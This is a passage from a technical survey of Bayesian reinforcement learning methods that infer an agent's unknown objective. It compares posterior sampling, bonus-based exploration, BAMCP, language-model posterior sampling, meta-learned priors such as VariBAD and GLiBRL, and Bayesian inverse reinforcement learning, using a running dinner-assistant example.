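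Zintgraf and colleagues compared posterior sampling with the Bayes-optimal policy in the grid with the hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal policy matches an agent that knows the goal from the second episode, while posterior sampling needs about six episodes. Posterior sampling draws one possible goal, takes the shortest route there and, if it finds nothing, draws another, which may be back on the other side of the grid. Each trip makes sense if the drawn goal is right, but the trips aren't planned together as a search, so the agent keeps crossing cells it has already ruled out. VariBAD, the learned method from the same paper, matches the agent that knows the goal from the third episode.

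Posterior sampling also never takes an action that is suboptimal under every hypothesis. It would not ask the dinner question, because it acts as if it already knew the user's taste. It also explores even when it cannot learn anything by doing so. If the user's enjoyment is hidden, the belief stays at 0.6 and the assistant orders spice on 60% of nights indefinitely. This earns 0.62 per dinner, compared with 0.65 for always ordering plain.

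### Paying the agent to be curious

Another option is to plan with the average model, as a certainty-equivalent agent does, and add a bonus to the reward wherever the agent is uncertain. In the dish example, any bonus above 0.05 makes the assistant try spice, even on the last night, when it can no longer use what it learns. The designer of the bonus has to guess the value of information, which the Bellman equation derives from the steps that remain.

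Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, address a further weakness of bonuses. Early on, the agent's estimate of the reward is unreliable, and adding a bonus to a bad estimate leaves the error in place. Their method shifts weight between the two:

$$r^{\text{EUBRL}}(s,a) = \left(1 - P_U\right) r_b(s,a) + P_U\, \mathcal{E}_b(s,a), \qquad P_U = \frac{\mathcal{E}_b(s,a)}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}.$$

Here $r_b$ is the mean reward under the current belief. $\mathcal{E}_b$ is a scaling factor $\eta$ times a measure of how much the hypotheses in the belief differ about the reward and the next state, and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is its maximum, which usually depends on the prior. The modified reward mostly favors learning when the agent knows almost nothing about an action, and shifts mostly to the mean reward as evidence accumulates. After each belief update, the agent solves the average MDP with this modified reward.

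Ma and Lee prove that the regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

again up to logarithmic factors, and that this matches the best possible rate once $T$ is large enough. They also bound the number of steps on which the policy is noticeably worse than optimal. The guarantees extend to a class of priors that includes a Dirichlet distribution for the transitions with a normal distribution for the mean reward.

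Ma and Lee tested EUBRL on small problems where poor exploration lowers the return. On Chain, a noisy five-state problem, it averaged a return of 3473 over 1,000 steps, against 3158 for posterior sampling and 3078 for the average model without a bonus. Two older bonus methods reached 3462 and 3465, so most of that gain comes from having any bonus. On Loop, EUBRL got 395 and the average model without a bonus got 233. The advantage was clearer in DeepSea, a grid where the agent must make a long series of moves, each with a small penalty, to reach the only large reward. Posterior sampling did poorly as the grid grew, and they suspect that it redraws its hypothesis too often.

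The method depends on the agent knowing when it is uncertain. Ma and Lee construct a problem with two actions and a prior that is confidently wrong about them. The uncertainty term starts small, and with high probability the agent keeps choosing the worse action for an unbounded number of steps. They also show that one common prior for rewards can violate the conditions of their proof when rewards are nearly deterministic, because the estimated spread, and therefore the uncertainty, can drop to zero too early.

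An exact planner can also fail when its prior is confidently wrong. Suppose the assistant has ten orders left and believes there is a 0.1 chance that the user likes spice. The Bayes-optimal policy is to order plain every time, so a user who likes spice never gets any. Posterior sampling would try spice on one night in ten, which offers some protection against a wrong prior but wastes orders if the prior is right.

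### Searching a tree of possible futures

The methods so far avoid planning over future beliefs. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, keep that problem and estimate its solution by simulation. Their algorithm, BAMCP, builds a tree whose branches are possible histories of actions and outcomes. Before each real action it runs many simulations, each with these steps:

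1. Draw one complete model from the current posterior.
2. Move down the tree, choosing actions by a rule that favours high average returns but still tries neglected branches, and let the drawn model generate the outcomes.
3. On reaching a new history, add it to the tree and play on with a simple default policy to get a rough estimate of the remaining return.
4. Update the average return of every action along the path.

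When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It then observes what really happens, updates its posterior and starts again.

The method is fast because it doesn't apply Bayes' rule inside the tree. The simulated users who reach each branch are still mixed in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give, as the two dinners show. Suppose that a simulation begins with a spicy order. In 60% of these simulations the drawn user likes spice, and they all go down the "enjoyed it" branch, where a second spicy order always scores 1. The other 40% go down the other branch, where the best second order is plain. After a plain first order, the simulations stay mixed 60 to 40. With enough simulations, the tree's estimates approach 1.46 for spice first and 1.30 for plain first.

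Guez and colleagues prove that as the number of simulations $N$ grows, BAMCP's value estimate converges to the Bayes-optimal value up to a precision the designer sets, with a bias that shrinks like $\log N / N$. They give no guarantee for a fixed number of simulations. The search can spend a long time on worse plans if the best plan starts with a series of poor rewards. It is also slow to identify the better of two actions with nearly equal values, such as 10.088 and 10.0836 in one bandit test.

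BAMCP got the highest score on all four benchmark problems, which had known rewards and unknown transitions. In a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect, it scored 965, and the best of the three other algorithms tested scored 671. One of those algorithms used an exploration bonus that had to be tuned for each problem to get its best score, while BAMCP used the same settings throughout. Much of BAMCP's speed came from sampling only the parts of a model that a simulation used, which made it 35 times faster in the maze.

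Another test is closer to inferring an unknown objective. The agent moves over an infinite grid in which each column has a hidden parameter $p_i$ and each row a hidden parameter $q_j$. The cell where they cross contains a reward with probability $p_i q_j$, so finding a reward is evidence about every other cell in that row and column. Posterior sampling in its usual form cannot handle this grid, because it would need to solve an MDP with infinitely many states. BAMCP only has to search near its current position, and it collected more reward when it had more time to plan. When Guez and colleagues swapped the priors for rows and columns, it collected less, and better planning did not make up for the wrong prior.

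### A posterior written in words

All of these algorithms need a belief that a computer can store and sample from, which is a problem when the hypotheses are statements like "the customer's router has outdated firmware". Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, implement posterior sampling with three language models. The first takes a text describing what the agent knows and how sure it is, and writes a plausible hypothesis. The second chooses actions that would be optimal if this hypothesis were true. The third rewrites the text after the episode to reflect what happened.

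In one test the agent had eight attempts to open a lock with a code of three distinct digits (720 possibilities). After each attempt it learned which digits were correct, misplaced or absent. In another test it had six attempts at the word game Wordle. The unknown code or word corresponds to $\theta$ because it determines which actions earn a reward. The verbal version of posterior sampling found the answers in fewer attempts than three other designs for language-model agents, although none of its prompts told it to explore. In Wordle, the strongest alternative did not perform significantly better, in the statistical sense, than posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it used a better reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-4o).

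The text is only loosely a posterior, and the experiments show several departures from Bayes' rule. On a simple bandit problem, the model that samples hypotheses mostly favoured whichever action had done best so far. Arumugam and Griffiths had to raise its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get exploration similar to the exact algorithm's. Exact posterior sampling has no such setting because the belief alone determines how much the samples vary.

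RiverSwim was harder. In a version reduced to three states, GPT-4o failed and the reasoning model o1-mini did about as well as exact posterior sampling. With four states, o1-mini failed too. It kept accurate counts of its observations, but its samples still gave non-negligible probability to transitions that never occur. The model choosing the actions also often planned badly even from an accurate hypothesis, so better inference alone would not have solved the problem. These models are now old, and Arumugam and Griffiths expected stronger ones to do better.

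Stronger models would not remove the limits of posterior sampling itself. Arumugam and Griffiths show this with a problem that has eleven actions. One of the first ten gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0, while the eleventh gives a small reward and reveals which of the ten is the winner. Exact posterior sampling never tries the eleventh action because it cannot be the best, so if all ten are equally likely to win, it makes 4.5 wrong guesses on average, each losing a reward of 1. Trying the eleventh action first loses only about 0.85. In their experiment, a variant that weighs each action's expected loss against its expected information gain found this strategy, but the verbal posterior sampler did not.

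The prior also caused problems. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed the possible faults and their probabilities but sometimes left out the real one. Even so, no other agent outperformed the one using this prior by a statistically significant margin. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the real fault, without marking it as correct, that agent did far better than the others.

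### A belief over candidate answers

A language model working on a maths problem is also uncertain about which answer will earn the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Beyond Markovian* to train models to change course when a line of reasoning is failing. For each training problem, their algorithm, BARL, samples five solutions from the model. The final answers of these solutions and the true answer define six hypotheses. Under hypothesis $i$, the correct answer is $y_i$, and the reward for a reasoning step is the increase it causes in the model's probability of answering $y_i$.

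BARL scores each step by its average value over the six hypotheses. The weight of hypothesis $i$ at step $t$ is proportional to

$$\pi(y_i \mid s_t) \prod_{t'<t} \exp\left(-\beta\, |r_{t'} - r_{i,t'}|\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the problem with the reasoning so far, $\pi(y_i \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives to $y_i$ if it has to answer at that point, $r_{t'}$ is the reward at an earlier step under the true answer, and $r_{i,t'}$ is the reward that hypothesis $i$ predicted. The product acts as a likelihood. With $\beta = 1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, a prediction that is off by 0.1 cuts the weight of a hypothesis by about 10% before rescaling. The model then learns to prefer steps with high scores.

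Averaged over four maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with BARL solved 60.3% of problems. The same model solved 58.4% with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer, and 59.6% with a baseline that also rewarded progress towards the true answer. Two larger models showed similar or smaller gains. BARL's lead over the progress baseline, the comparison that isolates the effect of the belief, was only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points for all three models. But BARL reduced length by a larger margin. To reach a given accuracy, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed up to 39% fewer tokens than with the progress baseline, and up to 50% fewer than with GRPO.

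Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can get exponentially more reward than one that ignores its history of rewards. In their example, the correct answer is at the end of one branch of a tree, and an agent that sees the reward at the end of each branch it tries can rule out the wrong branches one by one. A model solving a maths problem after deployment doesn't receive these rewards.

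BARL is further from exact Bayesian updating than its weighting formula suggests. The formula needs the true answer, so it can be used only in training. Including that answer also guarantees that the right hypothesis is on the list. The likelihood is a convenient choice with an adjustable $\beta$, and the first factor already depends on the reasoning the model has produced. At test time, the model keeps no explicit list of hypotheses and never applies Bayes' rule. Any belief it has is implicit in its weights and the text it has written so far.

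## Learning the prior and the update from related tasks

Most of the methods so far need a designer to supply a prior and an update rule that a computer can apply. For the dinner assistant, the prior is one number and the update is a line of arithmetic. A designer who wants a robot to handle a family of tasks usually has neither, but can often generate many tasks like those it will face. Meta-training uses these tasks to learn the prior and the update, and often a policy as well. At test time, the agent's evidence is still the reward it receives.

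### What meta-training optimises

Meta-training assumes a distribution $p(T)$ over related tasks. In each round it draws some tasks, lets the agent adapt to each one with a limited amount of experience, and scores the adapted agent. In slightly simplified notation, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* writes the goal as

$$\min_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\left[ L_T\big(A_T(\omega)\big) \right],$$

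where $\omega$ is the knowledge that all tasks share, $A_T(\omega)$ is the agent after it has adapted to task $T$, and $L_T$ is its loss on that task, which is low when the return is high. The survey describes $\omega$ as the prior for learning each task. Evaluation keeps $\omega$ fixed and uses tasks that training left out.

Methods differ in how the agent adapts. MAML (2017) learns initial network weights that a few steps of further training can adapt to a new task. RL² (2016) feeds the last action and reward to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network's weights stay fixed after meta-training, so it adapts only through its memory.

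A network can learn a prior that nobody wrote down. Suppose the dinner assistant's network trains on thousands of simulated users, six in ten of whom like spice, and has to predict whether each new user will enjoy a first spicy dish. If the network always answers with probability $p$, its average log-likelihood is $0.6 \log p + 0.4 \log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.6$. Once the network has the result of that dinner as an input, its best prediction for the next spicy dish is 1 if the user enjoyed the first and 0 if not, as Bayes' rule requires. More generally, the best prediction from any history is the average over the posterior, so training a network to predict well also trains it to approximate Bayesian updating. In this approach, called amortised inference, training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each update takes a single pass through the network.

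The learned prior of 0.6 reflects how many of the training users like spice. If only one in ten of the real users does, the network will start from 0.6 instead of 0.1, the same kind of error a designer could make by setting the prior carelessly.

### VariBAD

Zintgraf and colleagues built VariBAD (2019) to learn everything the exact solution requires, including the form of the reward function. They represent the unknown task by a short vector $m$, the latent task variable, whose meaning is learned in training. All tasks share one reward model $p(r \mid s, a, s', m)$ and one transition model, and only $m$ differs from task to task. The agent therefore infers a few numbers instead of the millions of weights in a neural reward model.

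The agent infers $m$ with an encoder, a recurrent network that takes in the states, actions and rewards so far, written $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$. This distribution is the agent's approximate posterior. Before the agent has any experience, the posterior is a standard normal distribution.

During training, a second network, the decoder, takes a sample of $m$ and predicts the rewards and transitions of the whole trajectory, including those after step $t$. The encoder receives only the steps up to $t$, but the decoder's predictions are scored against the whole trajectory. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this essential because it teaches the encoder to make inferences about states the agent has not visited. An encoder trained to reproduce only the past could store the user's reaction to a curry without learning what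 it implies about how they would react to a chilli.

The exact log-probability of a trajectory would require an average over all possible $m$, which is too expensive. VariBAD maximises a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid m)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(m \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\right).$$

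The first term rewards accurate predictions of the trajectory up to the horizon $H$. It splits into a sum over steps, with one part for the next state and one for the reward. If tasks differ only in their objective, the reward parts train the encoder to tell them apart. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's new belief is from its previous one. It penalises this difference, so a change of belief improves the bound only if the gain in prediction accuracy exceeds the penalty. Training sums this bound over many values of $t$, so the encoder learns to work with any amount of evidence.

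The policy receives the current state and the mean and standard deviation of $q$, which together form a learned version of the hyper-state. Standard reinforcement learning then trains it to maximise return over a horizon that can span several episodes. The policy can thus learn to explore when the standard deviation is large and exploring would increase later return, without any planning at test time. One could in principle train the encoder and policy on a single combined objective, but Zintgraf and colleagues found this unnecessary. They trained the two separately, which was faster and kept the objectives from interfering with each other.

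At test time, the agent runs only the encoder and the policy, and no weights change. A researcher can still use the decoder to inspect the agent's belief. In the grid with a hidden goal, the predicted chance of a reward dropped to zero in each cell the agent had searched, and the variance of $m$ dropped almost to zero once the agent found the goal.

The larger tests used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In two of them a robot had to run either forwards or backwards, in a third it had to match an unknown target speed, and in a fourth the robot's physical parameters varied. Within the first episode, VariBAD performed nearly as well as a policy that was given the task from the start. RL² was the only other method that adapted within one episode. It received less reward than VariBAD on one of the running tasks, and its training was slower and less stable.

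RL² is a natural control for this experiment because it is essentially VariBAD without the decoder and the decoder's objective. RL² also adapted quickly, so much of the speed comes from recurrent memory, and the explicit belief adds a smaller improvement. PEARL (Rakelly et al., 2019) also infers a distribution over a task variable, but it behaves like posterior sampling and performed well only from the third episode onward.

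### Faults of the variational approach

VariBAD lacks the guarantees of exact Bayesian methods, as Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge. You and Kurniawati list several ways the approximation can fail. The training objective relies on random samples of $m$, so its gradients are noisy. A single encoder has to handle every possible history, so its output for a given history may be worse than the best normal approximation, a shortfall called the amortisation gap. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution whatever the evidence, and the decoder learns to ignore $m$. Posterior collapse is worse for an agent than for many other uses of such models, because the policy has no other summary of which task it faces.

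A recurrent encoder's output also depends on the order of its inputs, whereas the exact posterior for a fixed task does not. This order dependence makes the encoder hard to combine with off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience in random order and usually need far less data than on-policy ones.

PEARL avoids the order problem by multiplying one normal distribution per observation, but You and Kurniawati identify a different fault in this method. Bayes' rule includes the prior once, so with $N$ observations each factor has to contain a $1/N$ share of it. Suppose the prior has precision (inverse variance) 1 and each observation adds 0.5. The correct precision per factor is $1/N + 0.5$, which is 1.5 for one observation and 0.6 for ten. PEARL's network processes each observation separately and does not receive $N$ as an input, so no single output is right for both cases.

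These faults are plausible, but the evidence that they limit VariBAD's performance is indirect. The experiments by You and Kurniawati compare the methods' returns and do not measure how far VariBAD's posterior is from the true one. Its beliefs were accurate in the small grid, at least.

### An exact update on learned features

Their own method, GLiBRL, restricts the model until the exact posterior has a formula. A neural network turns each state, action and next state into a vector of features $c$. The reward is a weighted sum of these features plus noise,

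$$r = c^\top w + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Meta-training learns the network that produces $c$, and all tasks share this network. Each task has its own weights $w$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, which together play the role of $\theta$. Because the network is nonlinear, the reward can be a complicated function of the state, but the reward is linear in the unknown weights.

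GLiBRL uses a conjugate prior, one for which the posterior has the same form as the prior. Given $\sigma^2$, the weights have a normal distribution with mean $M$ and covariance $\sigma^2 \Xi^{-1}$, and $1/\sigma^2$ has a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After one reward $r$ with features $c$, the new parameters are

$$\Xi' = \Xi + c c^\top, \qquad M' = \Xi'^{-1}\left(\Xi M + c\, r\right),$$

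$$a' = a + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad b' = b + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r^2 + M^\top \Xi M - M'^\top \Xi' M'\right).$$

The matrix $\Xi$ accumulates evidence about the weights, and $b$ accumulates the part of the rewards that the weights fail to explain.

Suppose that the dinner assistant's network has two features, one for spicy dishes and one for noodle dishes. It starts with $M = (0, 0)$, $\Xi$ equal to the identity matrix, and $a = b = 1$. It orders a spicy ramen, so $c = (1, 1)$, and the user enjoys it, so $r = 1$. Then

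$$\Xi' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M' = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $a' = 1.5$ and $b' = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}) \approx 1.17$. The assistant now expects another ramen to be worth 2/3. It splits the credit equally between spice and noodles, since one dinner cannot separate them. A curry, which is spicy but has no noodles, would help. If the user enjoys it, the mean weights become $(0.6, 0.2)$, and if the curry is worth 0, they become $(0.2, 0.4)$.

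The order of the dinners doesn't matter, because each one only adds a term to a sum. GLiBRL can therefore use SAC, a data-efficient off-policy algorithm. A standard identity for inverse matrices keeps the computation per reward proportional to the square of the number of features.

The exact posterior also provides an exact objective for training the features. The probability of a task's rewards, averaged over all possible weights, now has a formula. For the reward model, maximising it means minimising

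$$\sum_i \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|\Xi'_i\right| + a'_i \log b'_i \right),$$

where $i$ runs over the training tasks. The second term is small if some choice of weights explains nearly all the rewards of a task. The first grows with the size and variety of the features, so it penalises those that improve the predictions too little. The prior over the weights can stay as bland as the one in the example, because the features hold what the training tasks have in common.

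The policy, however, receives only the mean weights, without the uncertainty around them, because passing it the covariance reportedly made training very unstable (You and Kurniawati). GLiBRL also rescales the mean to a length of about 1, which removes another indication of how much evidence the agent has. After one enjoyable ramen, the mean is $(0.33, 0.33)$, and after a hundred it is about $(0.50, 0.50)$. Rescaled, both are $(0.71, 0.71)$, so a policy with this input cannot tell whether the estimate is based on one ramen or a hundred. GLiBRL has an exact posterior, but its policy cannot use it as the Bayes-optimal policy would.

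### How the exact version performed

You and Kurniawati compared the methods on tasks where the agent gets no experience before scoring begins. On three MuJoCo tasks with an unknown running direction or speed, GLiBRL matched or beat VariBAD, RL² and a transformer-based method by a factor of up to 1.5, after training for one million steps instead of their ten million. GLiBRL needed fewer steps partly because it used SAC, while the other three used PPO. It also beat PEARL, which used SAC and the same number of steps, by a factor of up to 1.8. That comparison is a fairer test of the inference, although PEARL behaves like posterior sampling, which puts it at a disadvantage when the first episode counts.

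MetaWorld is harder. A simulated robot arm trains on 10 manipulation tasks (ML10) or 45 (ML45), and then faces five others, such as closing a door or placing an object on a shelf. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on both versions. You and Kurniawati also ranked seven methods on each test task throughout training. The average ranks of four of them, where lower is better, give a more mixed picture:

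| Method | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| GLiBRL | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| RL² | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| VariBAD | 3.94 | 3.83 |

MAML, which has no explicit belief, ranked slightly better than GLiBRL on ML10. VariBAD ranked below RL² on both benchmarks, so its variational belief did not help on either. This is only limited evidence against VariBAD, because the original code did not include MetaWorld, and You and Kurniawati had to write their own version. They left PEARL out, citing earlier work in which it succeeded less than 3% of the time on ML10 after 100 million steps.

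An ablation that changed one component at a time makes it harder to attribute GLiBRL's gains to exact inference. GLiBRL had a low success rate on ML10 when the policy received the raw posterior means as input. Rescaling the means accounted for most of the improvement, even though the posterior was exact in both cases. Inferring the noise instead of fixing it in advance clearly improved predictions of the next state but made less difference to predictions of reward.

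### Agents already trained for many rewards

VariBAD and GLiBRL learn the policy and the inference together, from tasks that come with rewards. A behaviour foundation model separates the two. It first learns a family of policies from a large store of recorded experience without rewards. Rupf and colleagues then add inference at test time with an algorithm called OpTI-BFM.

The model learns features $\phi(s)$ of states and a policy $\pi_z$ for every vector $z$ in some space. Training aims to make $\pi_z$ the best policy for the reward $z^\top \phi(s)$. The model also learns the successor features of each policy, which are the discounted sum of features that the policy is expected to collect:

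$$\psi(s, z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi_z\right].$$

If the true reward is $\theta^\top \phi(s)$, the expected return of $\pi_z$ is $\theta^\top \psi(s, z)$. So the agent can evaluate any of its policies under any hypothesis about the objective with one dot product, and it needs no further training once it knows $\theta$.

The usual way to find $\theta$ is to label a large set of states with rewards and fit a linear regression. OpTI-BFM fits the same regression to the rewards the agent meets as it acts:

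$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i \le t} \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{i \le t} \phi(s_i)\, r_i.$$

This is GLiBRL's update for the mean, with a prior mean of zero, $\Xi = \lambda I$ and no inference about the noise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior.

To choose a policy, OpTI-BFM considers every $\theta$ within a certain distance of the estimate and takes the policy with the highest return under the most favourable of them. This amounts to maximising

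$$\psi(s_t, z)^\top \hat\theta_t + \beta \sqrt{\psi(s_t, z)^\top V_t^{-1}\, \psi(s_t, z)}.$$

The square root is large for policies that lead to features the agent has seldom seen, and $\beta$ scales this bonus. If each dinner is a one-step episode, then after the enjoyable ramen another ramen scores $0.67 + 0.82\beta$. An untried fish dish with a feature of its own scores $0 + \beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the assistant orders ramen again, and it tries the fish only if $\beta$ is above about 3.6. The bonus depends on how uncertain the agent is about an option's own return. Asking the dinner question has a known penalty and would get no bonus, so an agent using this rule would not ask it, and neither would one using posterior sampling.

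Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on three simulated robots with four reward functions each, using 50 features. On every task, OpTI-BFM took at most five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match a policy whose $\theta$ came from 50,000 labelled states. A variant that samples $\theta$ from the posterior also improved quickly, but was clearly behind on one robot. A method that searches the space of policies by trial and error, without using the linear relation between features and rewards, was slower. Updating $z$ at every step worked better than updating it once per episode. The inference takes little compute, at about 3.6 milliseconds per step compared with 0.8 for the policy alone.

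Each of those 5,000 steps came with a reward label. To save labels, Rupf and colleagues let the agent request one only when labeling the current state would reduce its uncertainty by more than a set threshold. On the easier tasks, it reached the same performance with less than a tenth of the labels. A higher threshold saves more labels, but the agent needs more episodes to collect the same number.

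They prove that, for a version that updates once per episode, regret after $n$ episodes with $d$ features grows no faster than $d\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes exact successor features and a reward that is linear in $\phi$.

### A prior over the values of actions

An agent can also keep a belief about the value of each action instead of the reward function. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SPICE. SPICE is attractive because it can learn its prior from poor data, such as records of an agent acting at random. Fellows and colleagues proved that earlier methods of this type can fall arbitrarily far short of the Bayes-optimal policy.

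A transformer takes the current state and the agent's experience in the new task as input. Seven small networks on top of it each estimate the value of every action. For action $a$, their average is the prior mean $\mu_a$, and their disagreement gives the prior variance $v_a$. SPICE then looks for direct evidence in the agent's experience. It weights each earlier step by how similar the transformer's internal representation of that state is to the current one, and computes the weighted count $n_a$ and average return $\bar y_a$ for each action. With an assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior is

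$$\frac{1}{v'_a} = \frac{1}{v_a} + \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu'_a = v'_a\left(\frac{\mu_a}{v_a} + \frac{n_a\, \bar y_a}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the prior mean is 0.2 with variance 0.04, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.09, the value Berkes and colleagues used in their navigation test. The prior then counts as much as $0.09/0.04 = 2.25$ observations. Two fully relevant steps with an average return of 1 move the mean to $(2.25 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 1)/4.25 \approx 0.58$. SPICE takes the action with the highest $\mu'_a + \beta\sqrt{v'_a}$, without changing any weights.

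For bandit problems, Berkes and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when $\beta$ rises as $\sqrt{2\log t}$, and that a wrong prior adds only a constant. But this constant can be so large that a user would find it hard to distinguish from a permanent loss. For example, suppose a user loves spicy food, and the assistant knows that plain food is worth 0.65 but has a prior for spicy food with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The assistant will first try spicy food when $0.2 + 0.2\sqrt{2 \log t}$ exceeds 0.65, which happens at dinner 13. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 25,000 dinners.

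The proof for MDPs needs the stronger assumption that SPICE's return estimates are correct on average. SPICE estimates the return from an earlier step by adding up the next few rewards and using its own prior to estimate the rest. If the prior is wrong about the new task, the estimates will generally be wrong too, so the evidence that should correct the prior contains some of its errors. Bandits do not have this problem because the reward is the whole return.

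SPICE was trained on data from mostly random choices, with random labels for the best action. On bandits with five actions and 500 rounds, it did about as well as UCB, a classical algorithm with no learned prior. A transformer trained to imitate the same labels had about a hundred times as much regret. SPICE had little chance to beat UCB because the actions' average rewards were independent of one another and earlier tasks contained almost nothing useful about the next.

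A learned prior can help more in the navigation test, Darkroom, where an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid towards a hidden goal. SPICE was trained on random movements with 80 of the possible goals and tested on the other 20. Its regret levelled off after a short warm-up within the 100 steps allowed, while the imitating transformer earned almost no reward. That transformer is a weak baseline, because its training labels were just the last action of a random walk. The difficulty of the test is also unclear, because Berkes and colleagues describe the reward in one place as 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and in another as rising smoothly towards the goal, which would make the goal much easier to find.

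### Tasks unlike the training tasks

Many of these tests are close to the training conditions. For example, when a robot has to run either forwards or backwards, both objectives occur in training, and the agent only has to infer which one applies. Zintgraf and colleagues predict two failures for VariBAD when the new task is unlike those in training. The encoder will make wrong inferences, because it learned its prior and its update from other tasks. The policy may also choose poor actions even with a correct posterior, because no similar posterior occurred in training. They expect that both networks would then need more training, but they did not test this.

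The first failure is easy to see with the linear methods. Suppose the assistant has one feature for spice and one for noodles. The user enjoys curry and mild noodles (each worth 1) but dislikes spicy ramen (worth 0). After the assistant tries the curry and the mild noodles, its mean weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$, so it expects the ramen to be worth 1 and orders it. The user dislikes it, and the weights drop to $(0.25, 0.25)$. But the predicted value of the ramen is the sum of the two weights, so it is still twice that of the curry. An assistant that follows its current estimate will therefore keep ordering ramen every night. After ten ramens, its predictions are 0.09 for ramen and 0.045 for curry.

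The assistant fails because no pair of weights can describe this user, even though every update is exact and it never receives a false reward. A third feature for "spicy and noodles together" would solve the problem, but learning one would not improve performance in meta-training if every training user's tastes simply add up. An optimistic agent such as OpTI-BFM would go back to the curry from time to time, because its uncertainty about ramen shrinks faster than its uncertainty about curry, but it would still have the wrong model.

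Rupf and colleagues extend their regret bound to this case. If the reward differs from the best linear fit by up to $\zeta$ on average, the bound gains a term proportional to $\zeta n$, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss per episode falls to zero. In their tests, OpTI-BFM still matched the benchmark policy on the standard rewards, which are not exactly linear in the features. When they added larger nonlinear parts to the rewards for one robot, the results became noisy. On some tasks, OpTI-BFM's performance fell slightly more than that of the policy with 50,000 labels, probably because OpTI-BFM uses the linear model to choose its data as well as to interpret it.

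All the updates above also assume that $\theta$ stays fixed, which is false if the objective changes during deployment. Rupf and colleagues had a simulated walker learn a target speed for 10,000 steps and then gradually changed the target. The standard version struggled to track the change because it still gave old rewards full weight. Giving older rewards less weight let it track the target much better. But if the weights decayed too fast, the agent never became certain enough and could settle on poor behaviour.

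MetaWorld is the hardest test of new tasks here because its test tasks require different manipulations from the training tasks. GLiBRL's results varied widely, with an average rank on ML10 of 1.48 for closing a door but 4.43 for sweeping an object into a target. SPICE's 20 unseen goals are a milder change because the room, the movements and the type of reward stay the same. Its success shows that a learned prior can transfer to new goals, but not that it would transfer to a new kind of objective.

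Ideally, an agent would notice when a task is outside its experience. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest using the errors of VariBAD's decoder as a warning. GLiBRL has a similar signal in $b$, which grows when the weights fail to explain the rewards and so widens the posterior, but its policy never receives this signal. In OpTI-BFM, the matrix $V_t$ depends only on the states the agent has visited. So with a fixed $\beta$, as in the experiments, the agent becomes more confident with every step, even if its estimate fits the rewards badly.

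## Inferring an objective from demonstrations

An assistant that receives no rewards can often still watch people do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such behaviour, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) puts the problem in Bayesian form. The agent still updates a prior over $\theta$ to a posterior, but the likelihood is now the probability of the person's action under each $\theta$ rather than the probability of a reward.

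### From actions to beliefs

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. The usual model of such a person is Boltzmann-rational choice:

$$p(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a')\right)}.$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of an action under $\theta$, as in the QMDP rule. The number $\beta$ measures the person's reliability. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best action almost every time. After a set of demonstrations $D$, the posterior is

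$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a')\right)}.$$

The transition probabilities are the same for every $\theta$, so they cancel out. This likelihood describes a person who is just doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts such a person with one who acts to teach.

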